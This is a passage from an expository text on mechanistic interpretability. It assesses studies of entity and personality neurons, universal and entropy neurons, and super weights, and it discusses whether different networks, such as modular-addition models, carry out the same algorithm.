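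Tasks that share components may not share an algorithm, although earlier researchers took shared components as a sign that they do. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also took part in a task about coloured objects. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, where a common algorithm is less plausible. The shared components might do something that any answer requires.

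Seventeen components of Llama 3.2 3B appeared in all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which were not analysed further. Of the three attention heads, one was an attention sink, and the other two attended to the tokens relevant to the task. Those two heads fit the idea of a reusable routine, while the sink looks more like general support.

### Neurons for people and places

Some individual neurons seem to be far more selective than these circuits. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons tied to one person, place or other entity. Their results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested on 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions.

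For each entity, the researchers used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and ranked the neurons by

$$\text{stability} = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

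A neuron with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 8 scores 18 because its response varies more with the wording. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues then multiplied each top neuron's activation by negative numbers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed an automatic check that the edit impaired recall of the entity without disrupting the model generally.

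The researchers also tried using these neurons to supply a missing name. They replaced the entity in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at that position to an average over many entities, and then set the neuron to a value. They tested this on 109 questions for which the correct answer was among the model's top five next-token predictions when the question contained the real name.

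| What the researchers wrote at "X" | Correct answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| The average entity only | 1.8% |
| The average entity and another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| The average entity and the right neuron | 63.3% |

One neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and allowing up to five raised this only to 42. The control with another entity's neuron shows that a strong push to an arbitrary entity neuron does not produce the right answer. Choosing the best of nine strengths for each entity favours success, but even nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time.

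The comparison with Trump tests selectivity against only one other person. The published list of neurons contains harder cases. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. These neurons may therefore respond partly to the final word rather than to one entity.

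This can't be the full explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, and the top neuron for Paris stayed the same when the researchers wrote the name in several other scripts. Still, an edit to the Madrid neuron that doesn't change answers about Trump might well change answers about the football club. A good test of selectivity needs near neighbours like these as well as obviously unrelated controls.

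The third question, whether an edit affects all instances of the target, also remains mostly open. Most of the evidence comes from two questions per entity, and 69 of the 200 candidate neurons failed the initial check. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that reliable single-neuron effects are common but not universal, and that their method could miss entities that the model represents with several neurons.

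### Neurons for personality

By contrast, edits to a model's personality can impair its other abilities. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested an earlier method, NPTI, which changes between 10,000 and 32,000 neurons to raise or lower one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPTI changed the model's personality as intended but also lowered its GSM8K math score by 5 to 66 points, from a starting score of 75.

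Their own method compares the activations of each neuron on 1,000 prompts that describe a person high in the trait and 1,000 that describe the opposite. It selects neurons for which the average difference is among the largest 0.5% in the layer, and which also have a large effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{high}} - \text{mean}_{\text{low}}}{\sigma}, \qquad |d| > 0.8$$

Here $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. This leaves about 1,400 neurons per trait. The edit adds a multiple of the average difference to each selected neuron, or subtracts it to lower the trait.

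The table gives average changes across the five traits, in percentage points. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TriviaQA questions test general knowledge. For both, the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected answer.

| Edit | GSM8K | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, raising the trait | −16.0 | +0.5 | −5.1 |
| NPTI, lowering the trait | −40.8 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
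| DPN-LE, raising the trait | −10.3 | −1.6 | −6.2 |
| DPN-LE, lowering the trait | −5.1 | −1.4 | −8.2 |

Changing far fewer neurons did much less damage to the model's math, but slightly more to its general knowledge. A weighted version of the edit, which changes some neurons less than others, reduced the TriviaQA losses to 4.0 and 5.9 points. The smaller loss in math may also be partly due to a weaker edit. Zheng and colleagues' headline personality score of 9.1 out of 10, compared with 9.4 for NPTI, uses the best strength for each trait, but they ran these benchmarks at a fixed strength that gave an average score of 8.0.

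Zheng and colleagues describe the selected neurons as specific to personality, but their selection rule can't establish this. It only compares two kinds of personality description, so a neuron that responds differently to them could also be important for arithmetic. The effect-size threshold is also fairly low, since between 21% and 41% of all neurons in layer 12 passed it, depending on the trait. They compared their edit with prompts and other editing methods but not with the same changes to random neurons, so it is unclear how much those changes would have lowered the scores.

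They interpret the lower scores as evidence that neurons serve both personality and general ability. This is plausible, but personality can itself affect the quality of answers. For example, after an edit that lowered agreeableness, the model gave an impatient answer to a question about a conflict at work, telling the user to "just tell them to deal with it". A model edited this way might skip steps in a math problem even if it can still calculate. To test this, one could give the unedited model the same personality through a prompt and see whether its math score falls as much.

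### What benchmark averages can hide

NPTI edits that raised a trait lowered the math score by 16 points but increased the average HotpotQA score by half a point. If Zheng and colleagues had tested NPTI only on HotpotQA, it would have looked quite selective. The HotpotQA average also combines a gain of 3.9 points for extraversion with a loss of 4.0 for agreeableness.

An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. If an edit makes 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right in a set of 1,000, the score stays the same even though 12% of the results have changed. On a smaller scale, the one-neuron edit in Gemma's E2B removed five loops but introduced three. Comparing answers one by one would reveal such changes.

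Narrow damage is even easier to miss. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions contains one about Obama, an edit that erased everything the model knows about him would lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The edit could also weaken the model's preference for many correct answers without changing them, because the model had preferred them by a wide enough margin. The model might then get slightly harder questions wrong.

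Researchers can look for damage to other behaviours by measuring changes in the margin and in the model's predictions on ordinary text, and by testing behaviours likely to share components with the target. A large fall in a benchmark score is good evidence that the edit is not selective, but an unchanged average score only shows that the edit did no widespread damage of the kind that benchmark measures.

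### How a perfectly selective edit can still be only a lever

An edit that passes all of these tests could still act on a neuron that the unedited model doesn't use. The idle neuron in the miniature model is normally inactive and affects only the answer "Prize", so writing a large value into it would be perfectly selective.

A selective edit can also start a process without determining what the process does. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) gives the example of a protein whose presence can trigger the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call such a protein a permissive cause of the process, and say that other causes are instructive. The neuron that made Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese may be similar, because pushing it selected the language but the rest of the model still had to produce the words.

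The evidence for selectivity is stronger for the entity neurons than for the idle neuron, because they respond strongly when the entity's name appears in the input, often in several spellings. Yona and colleagues also describe the neurons as necessary for recalling facts about the entity. But they used negative multipliers, which can stop a behaviour that would survive zeroing, as the inversion in Gemma's E2B did. Zeroing the neurons would be a better test of necessity.

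The strengths used to supply a missing name raise a similar doubt. A strength of 1 sets the neuron to its normal value for that entity, but the search tried values up to 200 times as far from the neuron's average. Counting the entities for which a strength of 1 is enough would show how often the neuron's ordinary activation can identify the entity.

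## Whether the same neurons recur in different models

In the study of repetition loops, one search procedure found an edit that reduced loops in each of six models, although the edits changed different components. One could call this result universal, but only in a weak sense. A search that tries many neurons and several operations will often find something that works, whether or not the models have anything in common. A claim that the models share something can mean four different things:

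| What the models share | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| A response to inputs | A neuron in each model is active on the same text |
| A causal effect | The same change to each neuron changes the models' outputs in the same way |
| A circuit | Similar components set the two neurons' activations, and similar components read them |
| An algorithm | Both models go through the same steps, whichever components carry them out |

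In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) draw similar distinctions and mainly study how neurons respond to inputs, which can be measured for every neuron in a model at once. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests also asking whether two components appear at similar stages of training and similar depths in the network.

### Why neuron numbers cannot be compared

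The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and the formula for an MLP block shows why. In an MLP block without gates, such as those in GPT-2, the output is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ are the neurons' reading weights, the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are their output directions, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Suppose we reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$ and reorder their weights to match. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it, so

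$$W_{\text{out}}P^{T}\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x + Pb_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}P^{T}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$$

The 4,096 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Medium can be arranged in more than $10^{13{,}000}$ different orders without changing what the layer computes, so a neuron's index within its layer is arbitrary. Trott makes the same point about attention heads. A layer's index is meaningful because the layers run in a fixed order.

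In the gated MLPs of recent models, a neuron's activation is $\phi(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. Reversing the signs of both $u$ and the output direction $v$ flips the sign of the activation but leaves the neuron's contribution to the layer's output unchanged. Two neurons in different models can therefore compute the same thing with activations of opposite sign, so a search for matching neurons has to allow for sign flips.

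We can reorder a layer's neurons without changing what the layer computes, but we generally can't replace each neuron with a weighted mixture of several others, because the nonlinearity $\sigma$ would give a different result. Individual neurons are therefore not just an arbitrary way of dividing up a layer, which gives some reason to expect that separately trained models might develop similar ones.

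### Matching neurons by their activations

To find counterparts, researchers run two models on the same text and compare activations token by token. For neuron $i$ in one model and neuron $j$ in another, the correlation is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i - \mu_i)(a_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation over the text. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion. The best match for neuron $i$ is the neuron $j$ with the highest correlation.

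A high best match can be misleading because it is the largest of tens of thousands of correlations. Also, if a layer carries some piece of information in any form, many mixtures of its neurons will correlate with it to some extent. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of them. They subtracted this baseline from the real best match and averaged the difference over the other models $m$:

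$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

A neuron's excess correlation is its average correlation with its best matches in other models, minus a baseline measured against mixtures of those models' neurons. If the best matches average 0.8 and the baseline averages 0.25, the excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but acknowledged that there is no principled threshold.

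### Neurons that recur across seeds

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared neurons across GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and training data but started from five different random seeds. Over 100 million tokens of text, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 Medium model (1.27%) were universal, meaning that similar neurons in the other models activated on the same inputs. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small.

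A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them, and matches tended to be at similar depths. Most universal neurons were inactive on most text and strongly active on a few kinds of token, as we would expect of neurons with one clear function. The most common type responded to a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.

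Given these figures, a randomly chosen neuron in one model is unlikely to have a close counterpart in another. But researchers don't edit neurons at random. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so they might make up more of the neurons found in a search for large effects than the 1% to 4% they make up overall.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through training by comparing one GPT-2 Small model with four others at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (three quarters of the way through). The table gives the percentage of universal neurons for three thresholds of excess correlation.

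| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the matches already existed at the first checkpoint. The threshold affects the number of matches much more than further training does, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 removes almost four fifths of the universal neurons. The 5.71% can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues judged each pair of models separately instead of averaging over all of them, and used only 5 million tokens.

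More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. If the label were reassigned at random at each checkpoint, only about 6% would have kept it. The matches therefore don't just reflect the choice of checkpoint. Persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle of the network.

Nandan and colleagues also found that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, whereas zeroing non-universal neurons changed them very little. The paper describes the second group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the MLP neurons. It would be very surprising if a model hardly needed them, so the group was probably smaller, but the paper does not give its size. The comparison also favours universal neurons because they tend to have large weights, so zeroing them may remove more from the residual stream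 than zeroing the same number of typical neurons. A fairer control would match the neurons for layer and for the size of their contribution.

The damage was greatest in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest why, since neurons that respond to single words are concentrated in the first two layers and seem to add detail to the model's representation of each word. Zeroing them all at once may leave later layers with a poorer record of the text. In that case, the neurons would be important but not tied to any particular behaviour.

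### From seeds to model families

Changing only the seed shows whether a neuron depends on the random starting weights. It doesn't show whether the neuron depends on the training data, architecture or tokenizer, because these stay the same. Neurons that respond to a particular token, the most common type of universal neuron, may be especially sensitive to the tokenizer.

Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed because they considered it the smallest possible change. If few neurons recur between models that differ only in seed, even fewer should recur between models that differ in more ways. This is a reasonable starting point but only a rough bound for larger models, which may be more or less alike than small ones. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the share of universal neurons falls as models get larger, but they had too few models to tell.

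The models' predictions show a different trend. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. Early in training, the predictions converged as the models learned how common each token is. They then diverged as the models began to use context, even though every model was still improving. The larger models' predictions later converged again, while the smallest models' predictions ended training about as different from each other as they had started.

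Two models trained with different seeds may differ in behaviour as well as in their neurons. Their predictions differed more on rare words, nouns and verbs than on common words such as "the". Researchers should check that both models show a behaviour on the same prompts before concluding that they produce it in different ways.

Comparing neurons between model families is also harder because their tokenizers can differ. If one tokenizer treats "unhappiness" as one token and another splits it into three, the two models have different numbers of activations for the same word. Gurnee and colleagues gave this as a reason for staying within one family. Researchers can work around this, for example by comparing activations only where both tokenizers end a word, but their results then depend partly on how they align the text.

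*SharedSAE* (2026) gives some idea of how much the choice of unit matters when comparing different models. It trains one sparse autoencoder for several models, so that the same set of units describes all of them. The paper compares this with matching units after the fact:

| Units compared | Typical correlation |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of the residual stream, best match in another model | 0.14 |
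| Units of separately trained autoencoders, best match in another model | 0.44 |
| Units of two autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds, best match | 0.77 |
| The same unit of the shared autoencoder, in different models | 0.89 |

The first figure does not measure how well MLP neurons would match, because the residual stream has no activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. The third is a useful baseline because even within one model, training the autoencoder twice gives units that match imperfectly. The correlation of 0.44 between models therefore partly reflects the autoencoders themselves. The 0.89 figure shows that the models' activations have much in common when described in the right terms, although the shared training was meant to find such terms.

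Researchers can compare models without matching individual neurons by looking at how each neuron's weights would affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this and found that neurons which raise the scores of a coherent group of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, and that neurons which lower such scores outnumber them near the end. This pattern appeared in all five GPT-2 Medium models and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so similar kinds of neuron appear at similar depths in both families.

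### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons, which regulate how confident a model is in its next token, are the best candidates for neurons that recur in different models and have a known function. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one of these neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. It had some of the largest weights in the model but hardly changed any token's logit directly, which is odd for a neuron with no later layer to influence.

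An entropy neuron writes to the residual stream in a direction nearly perpendicular to the stored vectors of all tokens, which lengthens the stream without favouring any token. The rescaling step before the logits shrinks a longer stream more, so every logit shrinks by the same proportion.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and one token's logit exceeds another's by 4. If the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5, the new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$. The logit difference falls to $4 \times 10/12.5 = 3.2$, and the probability of the higher-scoring token, counting only these two, falls from 98.2% to 96.1%. The order of the tokens stays the same however active the neuron becomes.

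In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in GPT-2 Small. They set neurons to their average activations and measured the effect on the model's predictions with and without the rescaling factor held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two effects were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding the factor fixed removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found that about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on the logits, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

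They then looked for the same pattern in other models. In LLaMA2 7B, a distinct group of last-layer neurons wrote mostly in directions with little influence on the logits and acted mainly through the rescaling. They report broadly consistent results for GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, although the effects varied. Every model must have some neuron with the largest share of its output in these directions, so finding one by its weights proves little. The better evidence is that such neurons also act through the rescaling when researchers change them.

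In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues also traced part of what activates one entropy neuron. They gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model less certain that a repetition will continue. The neuron's activation fell when they disabled the attention heads that detect and continue repeated text, so those heads help activate it. The experiment measured predictions on a given text, not loops in generated answers.

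Entropy neurons in different models are similar mainly in their causal effect. The evidence for a shared circuit covers its last step in several model families, but the detailed tracing back to attention heads was done in GPT-2 Small. These neurons are not specific to one behaviour, because they can change the model's confidence in any token.

### Super weights

Super weights are an extreme example of components that recur across models without being selective. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single parameter can leave a model unable to generate text. Such a parameter is one entry in the output matrix of an MLP block, and so one number in a single neuron's output direction. It helps create an extremely large activation that persists through the later layers on every prompt. Without this parameter, the model gives most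 of its probability to very common words.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), using the locations Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

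| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Zeroing two weights had almost no effect in each of five other models, three from the Llama family and one each from Qwen and Gemma. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all language models have super weights. Their evidence is weak because they chose the weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause unusually large activations. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that a search by size can miss the weights that matter, so the five models may have super weights that this search missed.

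*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern on a larger scale, in which many openly available mixture-of-experts models each depend on a very small number of experts.

Zeroing a super weight, in a model that has one, would stop the model from doing almost everything, including naming capital cities. A matched random control would almost certainly have no effect, and the same kind of edit would work in many models. We would still learn nothing about how models recall capitals, because the edit isn't specific to that task.

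Super weights are also poor targets for fine-tuning. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 top-ranked candidate weights of OLMo-1B on science questions, and the model's ARC-Easy score fell from 61% to 26%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised the score to 64%, although they ran this control only once.

### Why matching activations can hide different roles

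Correlation compares neurons' activations but ignores their output directions. If two neurons in different models always have the same activation but write in opposite directions, their correlation is 1, even though zeroing one might make a word less probable and zeroing the other might make it more probable.

In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons that raise the scores of tokens for years, such as "1970", and others that lower them. The neurons that lower the scores are active far more often when the next token is a year, perhaps to temper an overly strong prediction from earlier neurons. A neuron that promotes years in one model might therefore correlate with one that suppresses them in another, and the two could be mistaken for the same neuron.

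Two neurons in different models can have the same activations and output directions but differ in how much their models depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons within a single model. If a neuron has several near-duplicates in one model and none in the other, zeroing it might change little in the first and stop a behaviour in the second. The neurons' contributions can also differ in size, because correlation doesn't depend on the length of the vector each neuron writes.

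A match may also hold only on the text used to find it. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran into this problem when they looked for attention heads in two Pythia models that help distinguish the meanings of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In all of their original sentences, the clue came immediately before the ambiguous word, so a head that always attends to the previous word would have looked just as suitable. They therefore also tested sentences with "kind of" inserted between the clue and the word. The heads in the 14-million-parameter model were not very robust to such changes, while several in the 410-million-parameter model were.

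Neurons without a match in another model may still have a shared role. Stolfo and colleagues identified entropy neurons by their weights and effects, without checking whether those in different models are active on the same text. One model might also use several neurons to do what another does with one. The finding that only 1% to 5% of neurons are universal therefore limits how often we can expect one-to-one matches, but it is much weaker evidence about how often models share a mechanism.

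Researchers could test whether matched neurons play the same role by editing them in both models and comparing the results. For the neuron that stopped loops in Gemma's E2B, they could find the best match in a model trained from a different seed, invert that match, and see whether loops become less frequent. They would need prompts on which both models loop, and controls that invert other neurons with equally large contributions. They would also have to choose the match before seeing its effect on loops, since a new search for neurons that reduce loops in the second model might find one even if it has nothing in common with the first neuron.

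## Whether different neurons can carry out the same algorithm

Few neurons have close counterparts in other models, and the edits that stop repetition loops act on different layers in each Gemma model. These differences rule out a shared mechanism only if two mechanisms must have the same parts to be the same. If going through the same steps is enough, different neurons could carry out the same algorithm.

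For example, three tiny networks might each output the larger of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Their hidden neurons compute ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| Network | Calculation | On inputs 7 and 4 | With the hidden neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $y + \text{ReLU}(x-y)$ | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 |
| B | $x + \text{ReLU}(y-x)$ | 7 + 0 = 7 | 7 |
| C | $\frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(x-y) + \frac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(y-x)$ | 5.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 7 | 5.5 |

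The hidden neurons in A and B are never active on the same input, so a search for matching activations would not pair them. When the inputs are 7 and 4, zeroing the hidden neuron changes A's answer but not B's. A and B still follow the same procedure, since each starts with one of the two numbers and adds any amount by which the other is larger. C follows a different procedure that starts with the average. Whether models share a mechanism therefore depends on how detailed the description of that mechanism is. All three networks fit the description "outputs the larger number", but no two have the same weights.

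A neuron can be part of how one model gets its answer even if other models lack it, so its absence elsewhere doesn't show that it is only a lever. For example, the evidence that neuron 8079 helps Llama 3.1 8B name state capitals would stand even if no other model had a similar neuron. That variation would count against the claim that the circuit is universal.

### Multiple realisability

Multiple realisability is the philosophical idea that different physical systems can realise the same kind of state or process. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), Hilary Putnam argued that if pain were a particular physical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share that state in order to feel pain. He thought this unlikely and proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it and what it leads to. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences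 in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economic laws cover monetary exchanges, which might involve banknotes, a cheque or strings of shell beads. A physical description of all these exchanges would be a long list of unrelated things and would miss what the laws are about. A list of the neurons that do one job in each of fifty language models might have the same problem.

Lawrence Shapiro replied with a dilemma in *Multiple Realizations* (2000). Two realisations that differ only in ways that don't matter to the function, like a steel and an aluminium corkscrew of the same design, are not really different realisations. If the differences do matter, there may be little to say about both beyond the function itself. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro argue that systems count as multiple realisations only if they perform the same function in relevantly different ways,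 and that this is less common than many philosophers assumed.

Shuffling a layer's neurons, like changing the metal of the corkscrew, doesn't change how it works. Networks A and C are a better candidate for multiple realisation, but they share only the fact that they output the larger number, which is the behaviour we wanted to explain. An abstract description of several models is useful only if it predicts something beyond their ordinary answers, such as their mistakes or how they respond to an edit.

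### The same rhythm from different circuits

Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different elements can perform the same function. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder demonstrated this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. The versions had the same three model cells but differed in the cells' electrical properties and the strength of their connections. About 2% of the versions produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real lobsters, and some of these had very different parameters but almost identical activity.

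This is good evidence that similar behaviour doesn't require similar parameters, at least in a simulation. But not just any circuit works, since about 98% of the versions failed. All the versions also shared a basic design, with three cells inhibiting each other in a certain pattern, so at that level of description they had a common mechanism.

Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can respond differently to a disturbance. In 2012, Tang and colleagues in Marder's laboratory found that the pyloric rhythm, which drives stomach muscles, was similar in different crabs over a wide range of temperatures, but broke down in different ways when they heated the circuits further. Similarly, an edit that works in one language model and fails in another doesn't prove that the models use different algorithms. They might use the same one but have different backup components or tolerate different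 amounts of disturbance.

### Two ways to add on a clock

These questions are easier to test in small networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers can write down possible algorithms exactly. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small transformer did this by placing each number on a circle and adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this the Clock algorithm and found a second one, which they called Pizza, in networks trained on the same task with $p = 59$.

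Both algorithms place the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. With 12 numbers and $k = 1$, the number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Clock adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is 15 degrees around the circle, and doubling this angle also gives 30 degrees. But the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, and this makes the score weaker:

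$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Modulo 12, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases, while Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. When the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, as with 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, their midpoint is the centre and Pizza can't find the answer. Networks avoid this by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers far apart on one circle can be closer on another.

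Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with constant attention, which always gives both inputs equal weight, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. When they kept only one circle, this network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its mistakes depended on the distance between the inputs, as Pizza predicts. A network with ordinary attention did not show this dependence.

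The researchers then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention. Those with little attention tended to learn Pizza, and those with more tended to learn Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. Some networks may combine the two, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. So networks that give the same answers can use different algorithms, at least at the level of detail of these formulas.

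Even the circular arrangement of numbers is not universal among transformers that learn modular addition. By Zhong and colleagues' measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular arrangements, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Their cut-off was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls a circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity" of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues among its sources.

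### One family of circuits

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader class of tasks in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. The elements might be rotations of a clock face or ways of reordering five objects. They proposed that networks turn each element $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$ and then combine the matrices in three steps:

1. Look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
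2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the combined element.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

For rotations of a clock face, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the Clock score. Clock is therefore a special case of this algorithm.

A group usually has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and a network can use one or more of them. For the clock, these correspond to different frequencies. The researchers trained 50 networks on the 120 ways of reordering five objects, changing only the random seed. Most networks learned two representations, but they varied in how many they learned, which ones, and in what order.

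Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks show weak universality, meaning that they share underlying principles, but not strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every model. In the network they studied most closely, 7 of the 128 neurons handled one representation, 119 handled another, and 2 were always inactive. A network that had learned a third representation would need neurons with no counterpart in this one, even if it used the same algorithm of multiplying matrices.

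But researchers dispute whether the networks multiply matrices at all. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used an identical setup and concluded that the networks instead count sets called cosets. One coset might contain every reordering that moves the first object to third place. On this account, the network favours the answer $c$ that shares the most cosets with $ab$.

The evidence could support both accounts because the methods they describe rank the answers identically. In the representation that networks learned most often, apart from a very simple one, the trace is one less than the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place. Counting shared sets of the kind above gives that number itself. Subtracting 1 doesn't change the ranking, so we can't tell from the network's outputs which method it uses.

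Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how the neurons work together. They proposed a more detailed account and tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 new networks, whereas the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any. They found that many of the remaining networks departed from their account in specific ways. However, a failed proof is not evidence of a different algorithm, because the method makes pessimistic assumptions wherever an explanation leaves details open.

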